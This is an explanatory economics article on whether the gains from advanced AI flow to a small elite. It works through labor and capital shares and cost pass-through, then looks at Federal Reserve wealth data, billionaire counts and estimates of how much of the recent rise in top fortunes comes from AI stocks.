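# Would the gains from advanced AI go to a small elite? Theory, and the evidence from the AI boom

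## What does it mean for the gains from AI to go to someone?

Artificial intelligence creates economic value when it lets people make something more cheaply or make something new. Around 1820, David Ricardo asked who would end up with the value created by machinery, and economists have since asked the same about electricity and computers. AI has revived the question because a few companies have become enormously valuable since late 2022, and because their developers aim to build systems that could do nearly all human work. *BlackRock’s billionaire CEO warns AI could be capitalism’s next big failure* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the early gains were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure. Remarks like this usually leave "gain" and "go to" undefined, and whether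 the gains would go to a small elite depends a good deal on what both terms mean.

### Income, wealth and control

Income is what a person receives over a period, such as a year's salary. Wealth, or net worth, is what a household owns minus what it owes at a given moment. A young surgeon on $300,000 a year with $400,000 of student debt and no savings has a high income and negative wealth. A retired couple with a small pension and a paid-off house may have a low income and high wealth.

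Much of the wealth from a stock-market boom is in unrealized gains, which are increases in the value of assets that their owners have not sold. If a founder holds a million shares and the price rises from $50 to $80, the founder is $30 million wealthier but has received no money, and a fall in the price could erase the gain. National income excludes unrealized gains, so shareholders can become much richer in a year when measured income barely changes.

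The Gini coefficient is the usual single-number measure of how unequally income or wealth is distributed in a group. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person in a large group has everything. If ten people have $10 each, it is 0. If one of them has all $100, it is 0.9. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell gives US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and everyone earned the same return on it, the Gini for income would rise to equal the Gini for wealth.

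Shareholders have a right to part of a company's returns but may have very little say in what it does. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's 10 carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one. The founder gets 10% of every dividend and 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%. Pension savers could own the other 90 shares and get the other 90% of every dividend, but they could never outvote the founder. Whoever controls the company decides, among other things, whether to pay out profits or spend them on more data centers. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, he gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg choosing data centers over dividends at Meta.

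### Labor's part and capital's part

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, as wages and benefits. The capital share is the part that goes to the owners of assets, as profits, interest and rents. In rich economies, the labor share has long been roughly 60% and the capital share roughly 40%.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the labor share by dividing workers' compensation by output over the same period. The Bureau points out that a chief executive's pay and a low-wage worker's both count as labor income, so an AI researcher earning several million dollars a year helps keep the labor share up. The Bureau also uses gross output, which includes the part that only replaces worn-out equipment. That matters more for AI than for most industries because AI chips lose value quickly, by 30% a year according to an estimate Trammell cites. Some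 of what looks like a growing capital share may therefore be money that owners have to spend on replacing chips.

How much concentrated ownership of capital adds to income inequality depends on capital's share of national income. Trammell notes that two firms grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots, but this barely affects the overall distribution of income because carrots are such a small part of the economy. Suppose the richest 1% of households own 40% of all capital. If capital earns 40% of national income, their assets bring them 16% of national income. If capital's share rose to 80%, they would get 32% without buying any more assets.

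### How a gain reaches people

The most familiar way to gain from AI is through wages. If AI lets an accountant handle twice as many clients, her employer may pay her more, but if AI can do her job, her employer may lay her off. She benefits only if her real wage rises, meaning her pay adjusted for prices. For example, a 5% raise in a year when prices rise 3% is a real raise of about 2%. So if AI makes goods cheaper, it also raises the real wages of people who never use it.

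A lower price also gives buyers more consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to them and what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot but pays $20 gets $30 of surplus a month, which ordinary measures of income and wealth don't include.

Profits go to shareholders, as dividends or through a higher share price. But much of the revenue from AI goes to suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes these payments. AI labs, the companies that train advanced models, spend the most on researchers and computing power. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of that power from cloud companies. The cloud companies pay for buildings, electricity and cooling, and buy servers full of chips that Nvidia designs in the United States and TSMC makes in Taiwan. So part of an American's subscription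 fee becomes wages and profits in Asia.

Payments along the chain can include economic rent, which is income beyond what was needed to get someone to do the work or make the investment. If a chipmaker would have sold a chip for $10,000 but gets $30,000 because there are more buyers than chips, $20,000 of the price is rent. Governments also tax wages, profits and sales, and can pass the money on to people who have no other claim on the gains from AI.

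### Who gets the $40?

Suppose a service, such as drafting a standard contract, costs $100 to supply, including an ordinary return on investment. Many firms offer it, and competition holds the price at $100. AI then cuts the cost to $60.

If every firm can buy the same AI, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price reaches $60. Customers then get the whole $40, and the firms make the same profit as before. If only one firm had the AI, it could go on charging $100, or slightly less, and keep nearly all of the $40 until its rivals caught up. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, states that in a perfectly competitive market, a saving that only one firm enjoys does not reach prices at all.

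A monopolist has no rivals to undercut it, and one might guess that it keeps everything. It does if every customer would pay up to $100 and no more, since it can then charge $100 before and after. Usually, though, a lower price would bring in people who would not otherwise buy, and once the service is cheaper to supply those people are worth winning. RBB Economics gives a formula for the fraction of an industry-wide cost change that reaches the price, when each extra unit costs the same to make:

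pass-through = 1 / (1 + θ(1 + ε))

Here θ measures how weak competition is, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly, and ε measures how the demand curve bends, with 0 for a straight line. A monopolist facing straight-line demand passes on half of the $40. Its price, which would have started above $100, falls by $20, and its margin on each sale grows by $20. It also sells more, so its profit grows by twice as much as its customers' surplus. With two equal rivals who compete on quantity, θ is one half and about $27 of the $40 reaches customers. With four, $32 reaches them. Other shapes of demand can change these figures a lot, and according to RBB Economics there is little empirical work on what shape demand has.

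If many firms compete again but chips are scarce, AI can draft only some of the contracts, and lawyers draft the rest in the old way. The price of a contract stays at $100 because some customers still depend on the old method. Drafting a contract with AI saves a firm $40, so the firms bid against one another for chip time until it costs $40 more per contract than it did before. The owners of the chips collect the whole saving as rent.

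| Situation | Price of a contract | Customers gain | Drafting firms gain | Chip owners gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition, AI open to all firms | $60 | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| Monopoly, every customer would pay exactly $100 | $100 | $0 | $40 | $0 |
| Monopoly, straight-line demand | falls by $20 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Strong competition, scarce chips | $100 | $0 | $0 | $40 |

The present market for computing power partly resembles the scarce-chip case. Carpinelli and colleagues describe chip making and the other main hardware businesses as oligopolies, with few firms, high margins and large barriers to entry. They put the full cost of installing a rack of 72 advanced AI chips at about $4.5 million and its running costs at perhaps $0.2 million a year, while the quoted rent is $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. Large customers negotiate their own terms, and the hardware ages fast,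 so the gap is not all economic rent. Still, it would be hard to explain if competition had pushed the price of computing down to its cost. Patel mentions that Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, although much better chips have come out since.

Several firms along the chain can also have market power at once. When one monopolist supplies another, their pass-through rates multiply. With straight-line demand, each passes on half of any cost saving, so a $40 saving for the first becomes a $10 price cut for the final buyer. The total gain to be shared can also grow. In the model of *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), policies that increase price competition can leave users, AI developers and the firms that build on their models all better off.

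The old $100 was also somebody's income. If the $40 saving comes from paying paralegals less, customers gain what paralegals lose, and the economy as a whole is richer only once the paralegals do something else of value. Imas gave Patel the example of telephone operators, whose work companies automated between 1920 and 1940. The operators found other jobs, but at lower pay.

### Three claims that people run together

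Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, said in September 2025 that AI "will make a few people much richer and most people poorer" (Ma 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*). He may be right, but we need separate evidence that the rich gain more dollars, that their share of the total rises, and that other people become worse off. Suppose the rich start with a combined $1,000 and everyone else with $500.

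| | The rich | Everyone else | Share of the rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | $500 | 67% |
| The rich gain more dollars, but their share falls | $1,080 | $560 | 66% |
| Their share rises, but nobody is worse off | $1,200 | $525 | 70% |
| Everyone else is worse off, but so are the rich | $800 | $450 | 64% |

Headlines about the billions a boom has added to top fortunes establish only the claim about dollars, which would be true in almost any year of growth because the rich start with more.

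Wages can also rise while the labor share falls. If national income grows from $100 to $150 and the labor share falls from 60% to 50%, workers' total pay still rises from $60 to $75. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises the real wage and lowers the labor share over a certain range of values for how easily AI can replace labor. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses a different approach and estimates that further automation would raise average wages while lowering the labor share, though pay in some sectors could drop. Both results depend on modeling assumptions and concern an average or a single representative wage, which can rise even if most workers earn less. For example, if three workers who each earn $50 move to $40, $40 and $100, their average pay rises to $60 even though two of them earn less than before.

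"Worse off" also needs a comparison. If a worker's real wage rises 1% in a year when it would have risen 2% without AI, she is better off than last year but worse off than she would have been without AI. We can make the first comparison directly from pay statistics. The second requires estimating what wages would have been without AI, which is much harder.

### The boom and the automated future

All of this applies to two different periods. The first is the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, during which people have still done most of the world's work. The second is a future of full automation, in which machines can do all the work of producing goods, including making more machines. People might still have jobs in that future, and Trammell allows that wages might even be very high, but production would no longer depend on human work.

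Evidence from the boom does not settle what would happen under full automation, mainly because labor is still a bottleneck. In Trammell's illustration, a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns less and hands become more valuable. Robots that need no human hands would remove that limit, and building more of them would not necessarily shift income back towards workers. The labor share could therefore be steady today even if the limit is about to disappear. Trammell also told Patel that in a sense nobody has yet fully automated anything. He said the capital share in American computers and electronics has stayed at around 50%, counting the work that goes into parts and machines throughout the supply chain.

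Rising wages would be just as poor a guide. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as tasks of differing complexity, with machines taking over ever more complex ones. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex people's tasks can be and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they may start to fall earlier if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a baseline scenario in which full automation arrives within 20 years, and wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete. In another scenario, the collapse begins in year 3. An economist with only the first couple of years of wage data could not tell these paths apart.

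A fall in the labor share during the boom would also be inconclusive, since it might come from scarce chips or weak competition, as in the contract example, and both can be temporary. But the boom does affect who would own the assets if full automation arrives. Trammell argues that, without a strong tax on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were wealthiest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs.

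## How concentrated is wealth, and what has changed during the AI boom?

In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of American households owned 32.5% of the country's household wealth, and the poorer half owned 2.3%. Both figures come from the Distributional Financial Accounts, the Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates of how much wealth different groups hold. The top 1%'s share is the highest since the series began in 1989 (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*).

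The richest 0.1% of households hold nearly half the wealth of the richest 1%. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that these 136,779 households had nearly $28 trillion, or 15% of the national total. That is an average of roughly $200 million per household. The poorer half, about 68 million households, had $4.3 trillion, or roughly $63,000 per household, according to *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (FRED, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

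| Households, second quarter of 2026 | Wealth share | Total wealth | Average per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | 15% | $28 trillion | $204 million |
| Rest of the richest 1% | 17.5% | $32.5 trillion | $26 million |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | $68 trillion | $5.5 million |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | $54 trillion | $1 million |
| Poorer half | 2.3% | $4.3 trillion | $63,000 |

"A small elite" could mean any of the groups in the first three rows. The 9% of households just below the top 1% own more than the top 1% does, and many are headed by successful professionals and owners of ordinary businesses. According to CT Mirror (2026), a household needed about $12 million to be in the top 1% at the end of 2025.

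### The long rise since 1989

The top 1% held 22.8% of wealth in 1989 and 30.8% in the third quarter of 2024, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes charts of public data. Its share has risen by almost 10 percentage points since 1989, and 8 of those points came before 2025, so most of the concentration in today's figures is older than the AI boom.

The poorer half's share of wealth has fluctuated much more. Beren puts it at 3.5% in 1989 and 4.1% at its peak in 1992. Voronoi reports that it fell to 0.4% in 2011, after the housing crash. It is now 2.3%, nearly six times that low but still well below its 1989 level.

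Mortgages explain why the share can move so much. A household with a $200,000 house, a $180,000 mortgage and nothing else has a net worth of $20,000. A 10% fall in house prices would reduce that to zero, and a 10% rise would double it. Many households in the poorer half are in roughly this position, so a recovery in house prices can multiply their wealth within a few years while adding little to their share of the national total.

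The gap within the top 1% has widened and narrowed before. According to Osmonbekov, the average household in the top 0.1% was 6.5 times as wealthy as the average household in the rest of the top 1% in early 1998, near the height of the internet boom. The ratio fell to about 5 in early 2003, after the crash, and was 6.3 in late 2007, just before the financial crisis, and 6.2 at the end of 2019. It is now 7.7, a record. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the current gap looked more like the result of particular recent shocks than of a deep change in the economy.

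### Telling the boom apart from the pandemic

Many reports on top fortunes measure growth from the end of 2019. In the six and a half years since then, the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled, from $13.4 trillion, and that of the rest of the top 1% has grown 68%, from $19.3 trillion. But almost three of those years, covering the pandemic and its aftermath, came before the AI boom began in late 2022. The figures are also not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for part of the growth.

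The Fed's Survey of Consumer Finances, which interviews families every three years, makes it easier to separate the two periods because its 2019, 2022 and 2025 waves fall on either side of ChatGPT's release. *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (McMahon, 2026) reports the inflation-adjusted changes. Between 2019 and 2022, mean net worth rose by more than 20% and median net worth, that of the family in the middle, by more than 35%. Between 2022 and 2025, the mean rose 7% and the median 2%.

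American families added more wealth in the pandemic years than in the first three years of the AI boom. The pandemic gains also reached further down the distribution. Median wealth grew faster than mean wealth in those years, so the middle was gaining on the top, but from 2022 on the mean grew faster.

The quarterly accounts have a similar turning point. The poorer half's share of wealth peaked at 2.7% in mid-2022, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Federal Reserve data shows growing wealth gap in America*, and has since fallen to 2.3%. The share of the top 0.1% rose from 13% in 2020 to 13.8% at the end of 2024, a gain of 0.8 points in about four years. It then rose another 1.2 points in eighteen months, reaching 15% by mid-2026, and 0.5 points of that rise came in the last quarter alone. The share of the top 1% as a whole levelled off in the late 2010s and early 2020s, then rose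 again during three good years for the stock market, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026).

Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the top 1% gained about $27 in wealth for every dollar the poorer half gained. The top 1%'s wealth rose 10%, from $55 trillion to about $60.5 trillion, while the poorer half's rose 5%, from $4.08 trillion to $4.28 trillion.

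Small changes in the poorer half's share of wealth are somewhat unreliable, because the Fed revises its estimates. In January 2026, FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026) showed a share of 2.5% for the third quarter of 2025. The dollar figure the Fed published in September for the same quarter implies a share closer to 2.35%, if total wealth was about $174 trillion. A fall from 2.7% to 2.3% is probably real, but a change of a tenth of a percentage point from one quarter to the next may not be.

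### Who owns American shares

Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The figure was about 30% in 2021 and about 27% in early 2000, when the internet boom peaked. How widely the gains from a rising market are spread depends heavily on who owns the shares.

The top 0.1% of American households own $16.2 trillion in stocks and mutual funds, and the rest of the top 1% own $16.7 trillion, according to Osmonbekov. Together they own about 51% of the stocks and funds that American households hold directly. The poorer half owned 1.1% in early 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), and the households in between owned the remaining 48% or so.

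| Households | Share of household-owned stocks and funds | Average per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | 25% | $118 million |
| Rest of the richest 1% | 26% | $14 million |
| Between the middle and the top 1% | 48% | $460,000 |
| Poorer half | 1% | $10,000 |

If every share price rose 10%, the average household in the top 0.1% would gain about $12 million and the average household in the poorer half about $1,000. Wealth would grow by almost 6% for the top group and less than 2% for the poorer half, so the top group's share would rise. Rising house prices have the opposite effect, because they add a lot to the wealth of the middle but little to that of the top 0.1%, which has only about $2 trillion in real estate.

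The table somewhat overstates how concentrated share ownership is because it leaves out shares held in workplace retirement plans, which the Fed counts as a separate kind of asset. Those plans matter far more to households in the middle than to those at the top. The top 0.1% has $230 billion in defined-contribution plans such as 401(k)s, less than 1% of its wealth.

### How the Fed builds the accounts

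*Introducing the Distributional Financial Accounts of the United States* (Batty, Bricker and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Fed combines two sources to estimate the distribution of wealth among American households each quarter. The Financial Accounts record the household sector's total stock, housing, debt and so on every quarter, but not which households have them. The Survey of Consumer Finances records who has what, but only every three years.

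For each kind of asset and debt, the Fed calculates each group's share from the survey and applies it to the quarterly total. It adds data from a published rich list because the survey excludes the Forbes 400 by design. For quarters between surveys, it estimates these shares with a statistical method guided by other quarterly data.

Rising stock prices can increase the top group's estimated share of wealth between Fed surveys, even if no one buys or sells anything. Suppose households own $50 of stocks and $50 of houses, and the survey finds that the top group has half of the stocks and a tenth of the houses. Its wealth is $25 + $5 = $30, or 30% of the total. If stocks then rise 40%, the group has $35 + $5 = $40 out of $120, or 33%.

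This method is sound as long as the fractions hold, but it assumes that every group owns the same mix of stocks, as Zwick pointed out to Osmonbekov. That assumption matters a good deal for AI. If the top 0.1% owns more Nvidia and the rich just below them own more utilities, the accounts won't show the difference. In effect, they credit a founder whose company triples in value with the return on the average share, at least until a new survey or rich list picks up the gain.

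The accounts also don't track particular households. Some people in the top 0.1% in 2026 were not in it in 2019, and some of the 2019 members have dropped out. If the top 0.1% doubled its wealth, the fortunes at the top are twice as large, but the families in that group in 2019 may have done better or worse than that.

### Has the 2025 survey changed the picture?

The Fed last updated the quarterly accounts on September 18, 2026 (FRED, *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%*, 2026), three weeks before it published the results of its 2025 survey on October 9. The accounts' figures for the boom so far are therefore presumably based on what families told interviewers in 2022, updated using market prices. The new survey provides the first chance to check those figures against newer answers.

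The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) gives a less alarming picture than the accounts do. It finds that most families had moderate increases in net worth, and its summary calls wealth inequality "little changed". Bureaucracy Times' blog post *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) disputes that description, mainly on the basis of figures for the bottom of the distribution. Median net worth in the poorest quarter of families fell 56%, from $3,800 to $1,700. It also fell 23%, to $33,000, for families under 35 and 25%, to $36,800, for Black families.

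These losses matter to people with very little to fall back on, but they barely affect the national shares. A loss of $2,100 for each of the roughly 34 million households in the poorest quarter would total about $70 billion, or 0.04% of household wealth. Some of the losses also partly reverse earlier gains. The median for Black families had risen 60% between 2019 and 2022, so even after the fall it was about 20% higher than in 2019.

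The most widely repeated figure, reported in *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (Rugaber, 2026), is a 31% rise in the median net worth of the richest tenth of families. This group is the tenth with the highest usual income, which overlaps with the wealthiest tenth but isn't the same. McMahon reports that the group's mean net worth rose only 6%. Mean wealth for all families rose 7%, so the group's share of wealth can hardly have grown and may have fallen. The largest fortunes in the group, which weigh most in a mean, must have grown much less than the typical family's wealth.

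The rise in the overall median, from $211,100 to $215,900, could be due to chance. The survey interviewed 4,367 families, and another sample would have given slightly different answers. Bureaucracy Times calculates that the change has a standard error, the typical size of such chance differences, of about $10,400. That is more than twice the change, so the true median may have risen by somewhat more than 2% or may have fallen.

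The survey and the accounts may well both be right. The survey stops in 2025, and the accounts show the top 0.1% gaining fastest after that. The survey also leaves out the Forbes 400, whose fortunes have grown enormously. But if the survey is right that the affluent as a group did not widen their lead between 2022 and 2025, the Fed may have to revise down some of the rise at the top when it adds the new survey data to the accounts.

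The survey and the accounts have disagreed before. *Income and Wealth Inequality in the United States* uses the survey alone and finds that the top 1% held 35% of wealth in 2022, down from a peak of 39% in 2016, because rising house prices favored the middle class. By that measure, the 32.5% in the accounts would not be a record. The levels differ partly because the accounts include pensions that employers have promised to workers, which the survey's usual measure of net worth omits. It seems safe to say that the top 1% owns about a third of American wealth, much more than in 1989, but it is less certain that the present share is the highest in decades.

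### Counting billionaires

Lists of billionaires cover a far smaller group, but they value fortunes individually, so they can capture a founder's gains that the Fed's method averages away. Forbes's March 2026 list counted 3,428 billionaires worldwide with a combined $20.1 trillion, up from 3,028 with $16.1 trillion a year earlier. The total grew by 25% and the number of people by 13%, so the average fortune rose by about 10%, from $5.3 billion to $5.9 billion. Part of the growth in any such total comes from people who were already worth, say, $900 million and then passed $1 billion, which adds their whole fortune to the total.

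Altrata, a company that sells data on wealthy people, counted 3,795 billionaires in 2025, together worth $15.1 trillion (Boggs, 2026, *AI boom helps fuel surge in global billionaire wealth, report says*). That is 367 more people than on the Forbes list, but $5 trillion less wealth.

The dates explain some of this. Altrata's census describes 2025, while Forbes used prices from early 2026. But in a rising market, the later date should give Forbes more billionaires as well as richer ones, and Forbes counts fewer. The average fortune is about $4.0 billion in Altrata's count and $5.9 billion in Forbes's, so the two must also value or group fortunes differently.

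Estimates of billionaires' wealth probably differ partly because they treat family holdings differently. Forbes credits a founder with shares that a spouse and children hold, while splitting such a fortune among the relatives produces more billionaires, each with less. The difficulty of valuing private companies is another likely reason. A listed share has a price every trading day, but before SpaceX went public in June 2026, analysts had to choose between the price in the last private sale, a comparison with similar listed firms, and a discount because the shares were hard to sell. For the largest fortunes, that choice can change the estimate by tens of billions of dollars.

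Both counts put billionaire wealth at a record high, and Altrata's also shows it becoming more concentrated among billionaires. Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*, reports that 29 people with more than $50 billion each held $4.1 trillion in 2025, or 27.2% of all billionaire wealth. People above that line held 16.3% in 2023 and 7.2% in 2017. This comparison overstates the trend a little, because the line stays at $50 billion while fortunes and prices rise. Only ten people were above it in 2017, so the figures compare the top 10 then with the top 29 now. Still, the 29 average about $141 billion each, while the other 3,766 billionaires average about $2.9 billion. Altrata's research director named AI as the main cause, but warned against treating any estimate of its effect as precise.

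Even the higher Forbes total is less than the $28 trillion held by America's top 0.1%. Most of the wealth at the top of the American distribution belongs to people with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, who are not on any billionaire list.

### The world as a whole

The *World Inequality Report 2026*, from the World Inequality Lab in Paris, estimates that the richest 10% of adults own three-quarters of the world's wealth, the richest 1% about 37%, and the poorer half 2%. These shares are close to the American ones. But the people in these global groups are much poorer than their American counterparts, since the world's poorer half live mostly in low- and middle-income countries and include very few Americans who are not deep in debt. Someone with $63,000, the average for the poorer half of American households, would be well above the middle of the world distribution.

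The Lab also estimates that the richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 adults, own about three times as much as the poorer half of humanity. Their share of global wealth has risen from almost 4% in 1995 to more than 6% now. As in the United States, most of the years in which the richest pulled away came before ChatGPT. Global estimates are rougher than American ones because many countries have no regular wealth survey and some of the largest fortunes are in offshore accounts.

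## How much of the new wealth at the top comes from AI?

The richest 0.1% of American households gained $14.5 trillion between the end of 2019 and June 2026, and about $10 trillion of that came from stocks and mutual funds. Ensign and Lahart (2026) calculated both figures from the Federal Reserve's accounts for the Wall Street Journal article *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich*. AI can't be responsible for all of the $10 trillion, because the period starts almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

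Ensign and Lahart also report that the group's wealth has grown by roughly 50% since 2022. That implies the group had about $18.7 trillion in 2022, after gaining some $5 trillion before the AI boom, and has gained about $9.3 trillion during it. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) puts the group's stocks and funds at $11.3 trillion in early 2025. By mid-2026 they were worth $16.2 trillion, so nearly half of the $10 trillion stock-market gain came in those fifteen months, although revisions to the data may explain part of the jump.

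### AI's part in the market's rise

Analysts usually estimate AI's contribution by dividing the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, into AI-related companies and the rest, and comparing how much value each group has added. Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan, drew up the most widely used list of AI-related companies. According to *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026), the list has 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. In October 2026 these 41 companies made up 49% of the index's value.

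JPMorgan calculated in September 2025 that AI-related stocks had produced 75% of the index's returns since ChatGPT's release (Econofact, *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT?*, 2026). Bianco's figure for the period up to May 2026 is 70% (MoneyShow, 2026). Morningstar's *3 years of the AI stock market boom in charts* breaks down the rise of a broader American index by industry, so chip companies can be counted separately.

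| Source | Companies counted | Period | Part of the market's rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Econofact, citing JPMorgan | AI-related companies | Nov. 2022 to Sept. 2025 | 75% |
| MoneyShow, citing Bianco | 41 AI-related companies | Nov. 2022 to May 2026 | 70% |
| Morningstar | Chip companies | May 2023 to May 2026 | 27% |
| Morningstar | Nvidia alone | May 2023 to May 2026 | 14% |

The higher estimates count the whole rise in the shares of companies such as Amazon and Meta as a gain from AI, even though Amazon also runs a huge retail business and Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Counting only chip companies gives too low a figure because it leaves out the cloud companies that rent out the chips.

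The higher estimates also treat all of an AI company's growth as if it would not have happened without AI. Moneycontrol's *AI boom fuels 75% of S&P 500 gains since ChatGPT launch* allows a rough correction, because it reports that the 29 direct AI stocks had risen 181%, while the index without AI companies had risen 25%. If AI companies made up $29 of every $100 of the index at the start, as a 75% contribution roughly implies, they would have added about $52 and the other companies about $18. If the AI companies had risen only 25% like the rest, they would have added $7. The extra $45 is about 64% of the total rise of $70.

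Even 64% may be too high, since some of these companies were outgrowing the market before ChatGPT. Some of the rise since ChatGPT's release was also a recovery from the slump of 2022, since the bull market had begun less than two months earlier, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

### A rough estimate for the top 0.1%

Stocks supplied two-thirds of the top group's gain over the whole period. If they supplied the same share after 2022, they added about $6.4 trillion. AI's part of that would be $4.5 trillion if we attribute 70% to AI, or $1.7 trillion if we count only the chip companies' 27%.

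Two other estimates fall between these. Pringle (2026), in *Get used to the K-shaped economy. It’s likely here until 2035*, reports that the consultancy Oxford Economics estimates AI has raised American household wealth by more than 7%, mostly for people with high incomes. Household wealth was about $174 trillion in late 2025, so a 7% increase would be about $11 trillion. The top 0.1% owns a quarter of household stocks and funds, and a quarter of $11 trillion is a little under $3 trillion.

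The other estimate uses the stocks households own. *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Pantheon Macroeconomics calculation that household holdings of the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) rose by $3.8 trillion in 2025. According to Axios, all household stock portfolios together rose by $10.3 trillion that year, so the seven companies accounted for about 37% of the gain. Applying that share to the top group's $6.4 trillion would give $2.4 trillion.

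AI has probably added between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion to the wealth of the top 0.1%. That would be between a fifth and a half of the group's gain since 2022, and at most about a third of its gain since 2019. These are rough estimates, and they leave out most of the growth of privately held AI companies.

Much of the remainder has little to do with AI. Carlson (2026) reports in *The Rich Are Getting Richer. So Is Everyone Else* that nearly all American households with at least $100 million own a private business. Ensign and Lahart give the owner of a group of car dealerships as a typical member of the top 0.1%. The top 0.1%'s share of wealth also began rising long before the AI boom. It was 7.1% in the late 1970s and is 15.7% now, according to research summarized by GlobeSt (2026).

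### Individual fortunes

AI matters more among the very largest fortunes. Gabriel Zucman, an economist at Berkeley and the Paris School of Economics, found that the 19 richest American households held 1.2% of the country's wealth in 2023 and 1.8% in 2024, as Quartz reports. Their share had taken four decades to rise from 0.1% to 1.2%.

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia in 1993, is the clearest example of someone who made a fortune from AI. His stake of nearly 4% is worth $175 billion, 50 times its value seven years earlier, according to The Economist's *AI wealth concentration sparks debate over redistribution*. Morningstar reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $3.4 billion to $60.4 billion in three years.

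Most of the other people at the top were already extremely rich. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск знову очолив список найбагатших американців за версією Forbes* (2026) reports that Huang is eighth on Forbes's September 2026 list of the 400 richest Americans, with an estimated $199 billion. The seven people ahead of him are Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Page, Michael Dell, Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison, who all founded or built up their main companies well before ChatGPT. AI may still have caused much of their recent gains, since Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle sell computing power to AI developers.

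Musk's wealth doubled in a year to $908 billion. The 400 richest Americans gained $1.4 trillion, reaching $8 trillion, according to CultureMap Austin's *8 Austin billionaires land on Forbes' 2026 list of richest Americans* (2026). Musk accounts for about a third of that increase. It is hard to say how much of his gain comes from AI. Business Today's *AI gold rush* (2026) calls his AI company, xAI, an increasingly important contributor, but he also owns large stakes in Tesla and SpaceX, which make cars and rockets.

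Ellison's fortune, by contrast, seems to have fallen. He owns about 40% of Oracle, the software and cloud company he co-founded in 1977. *Meet the world's 29 'super-billionaires' fueling the wealth gap* (Burleigh, 2025) put his wealth at $286.5 billion in November 2025, using data from Altrata. Forbes put it at $204 billion ten months later. Altrata and Forbes value fortunes differently, but a gap of more than $80 billion probably reflects a real loss as well.

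Founders of AI labs have become rich much faster, though from a lower base. Investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion in January 2024 and $852 billion in March 2026, according to Morningstar. Anthropic's valuation rose from $21 billion in July 2024 to $900 billion in May 2026. The Economist reports that Anthropic's latest funding round more than doubled the estimated wealth of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A founder's 1% stake in OpenAI would have grown from $860 million to $8.5 billion, before allowing for new shares that shrink each existing owner's percentage. These valuations also include new money from investors, so they overstate how much the original owners gained.

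Employees paid in shares have gained at the same rate. Someone who received $500,000 of Anthropic shares at the July 2024 valuation would have had about $21 million by May 2026, again before dilution. That is enough for the top 1% of American households by wealth but not the top 0.1%, which already required $45.8 million in 2022. About $20.5 million of the total is a return on an asset rather than pay for work.

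The newly rich still hold a small part of the money at the top, and AI has so far added more to existing fortunes than it has created in new ones. Of the 34 newcomers to the Forbes 400 in 2026, more than ten made their fortunes in AI, and the least wealthy person on the list had $4.4 billion. If a dozen AI newcomers had $10 billion each, their combined $120 billion would be less than a tenth of the list's gain for the year.

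### What else raised the top

The Fed's data can't show how much of the top group's gain came from AI because, as Zwick points out, the accounts assume that every group holds the same mix of stocks. The estimate of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion rests on the same assumption. The true figure is higher if the top 0.1% owns more than its share of Nvidia, and lower if its members mostly own shares in older family companies.

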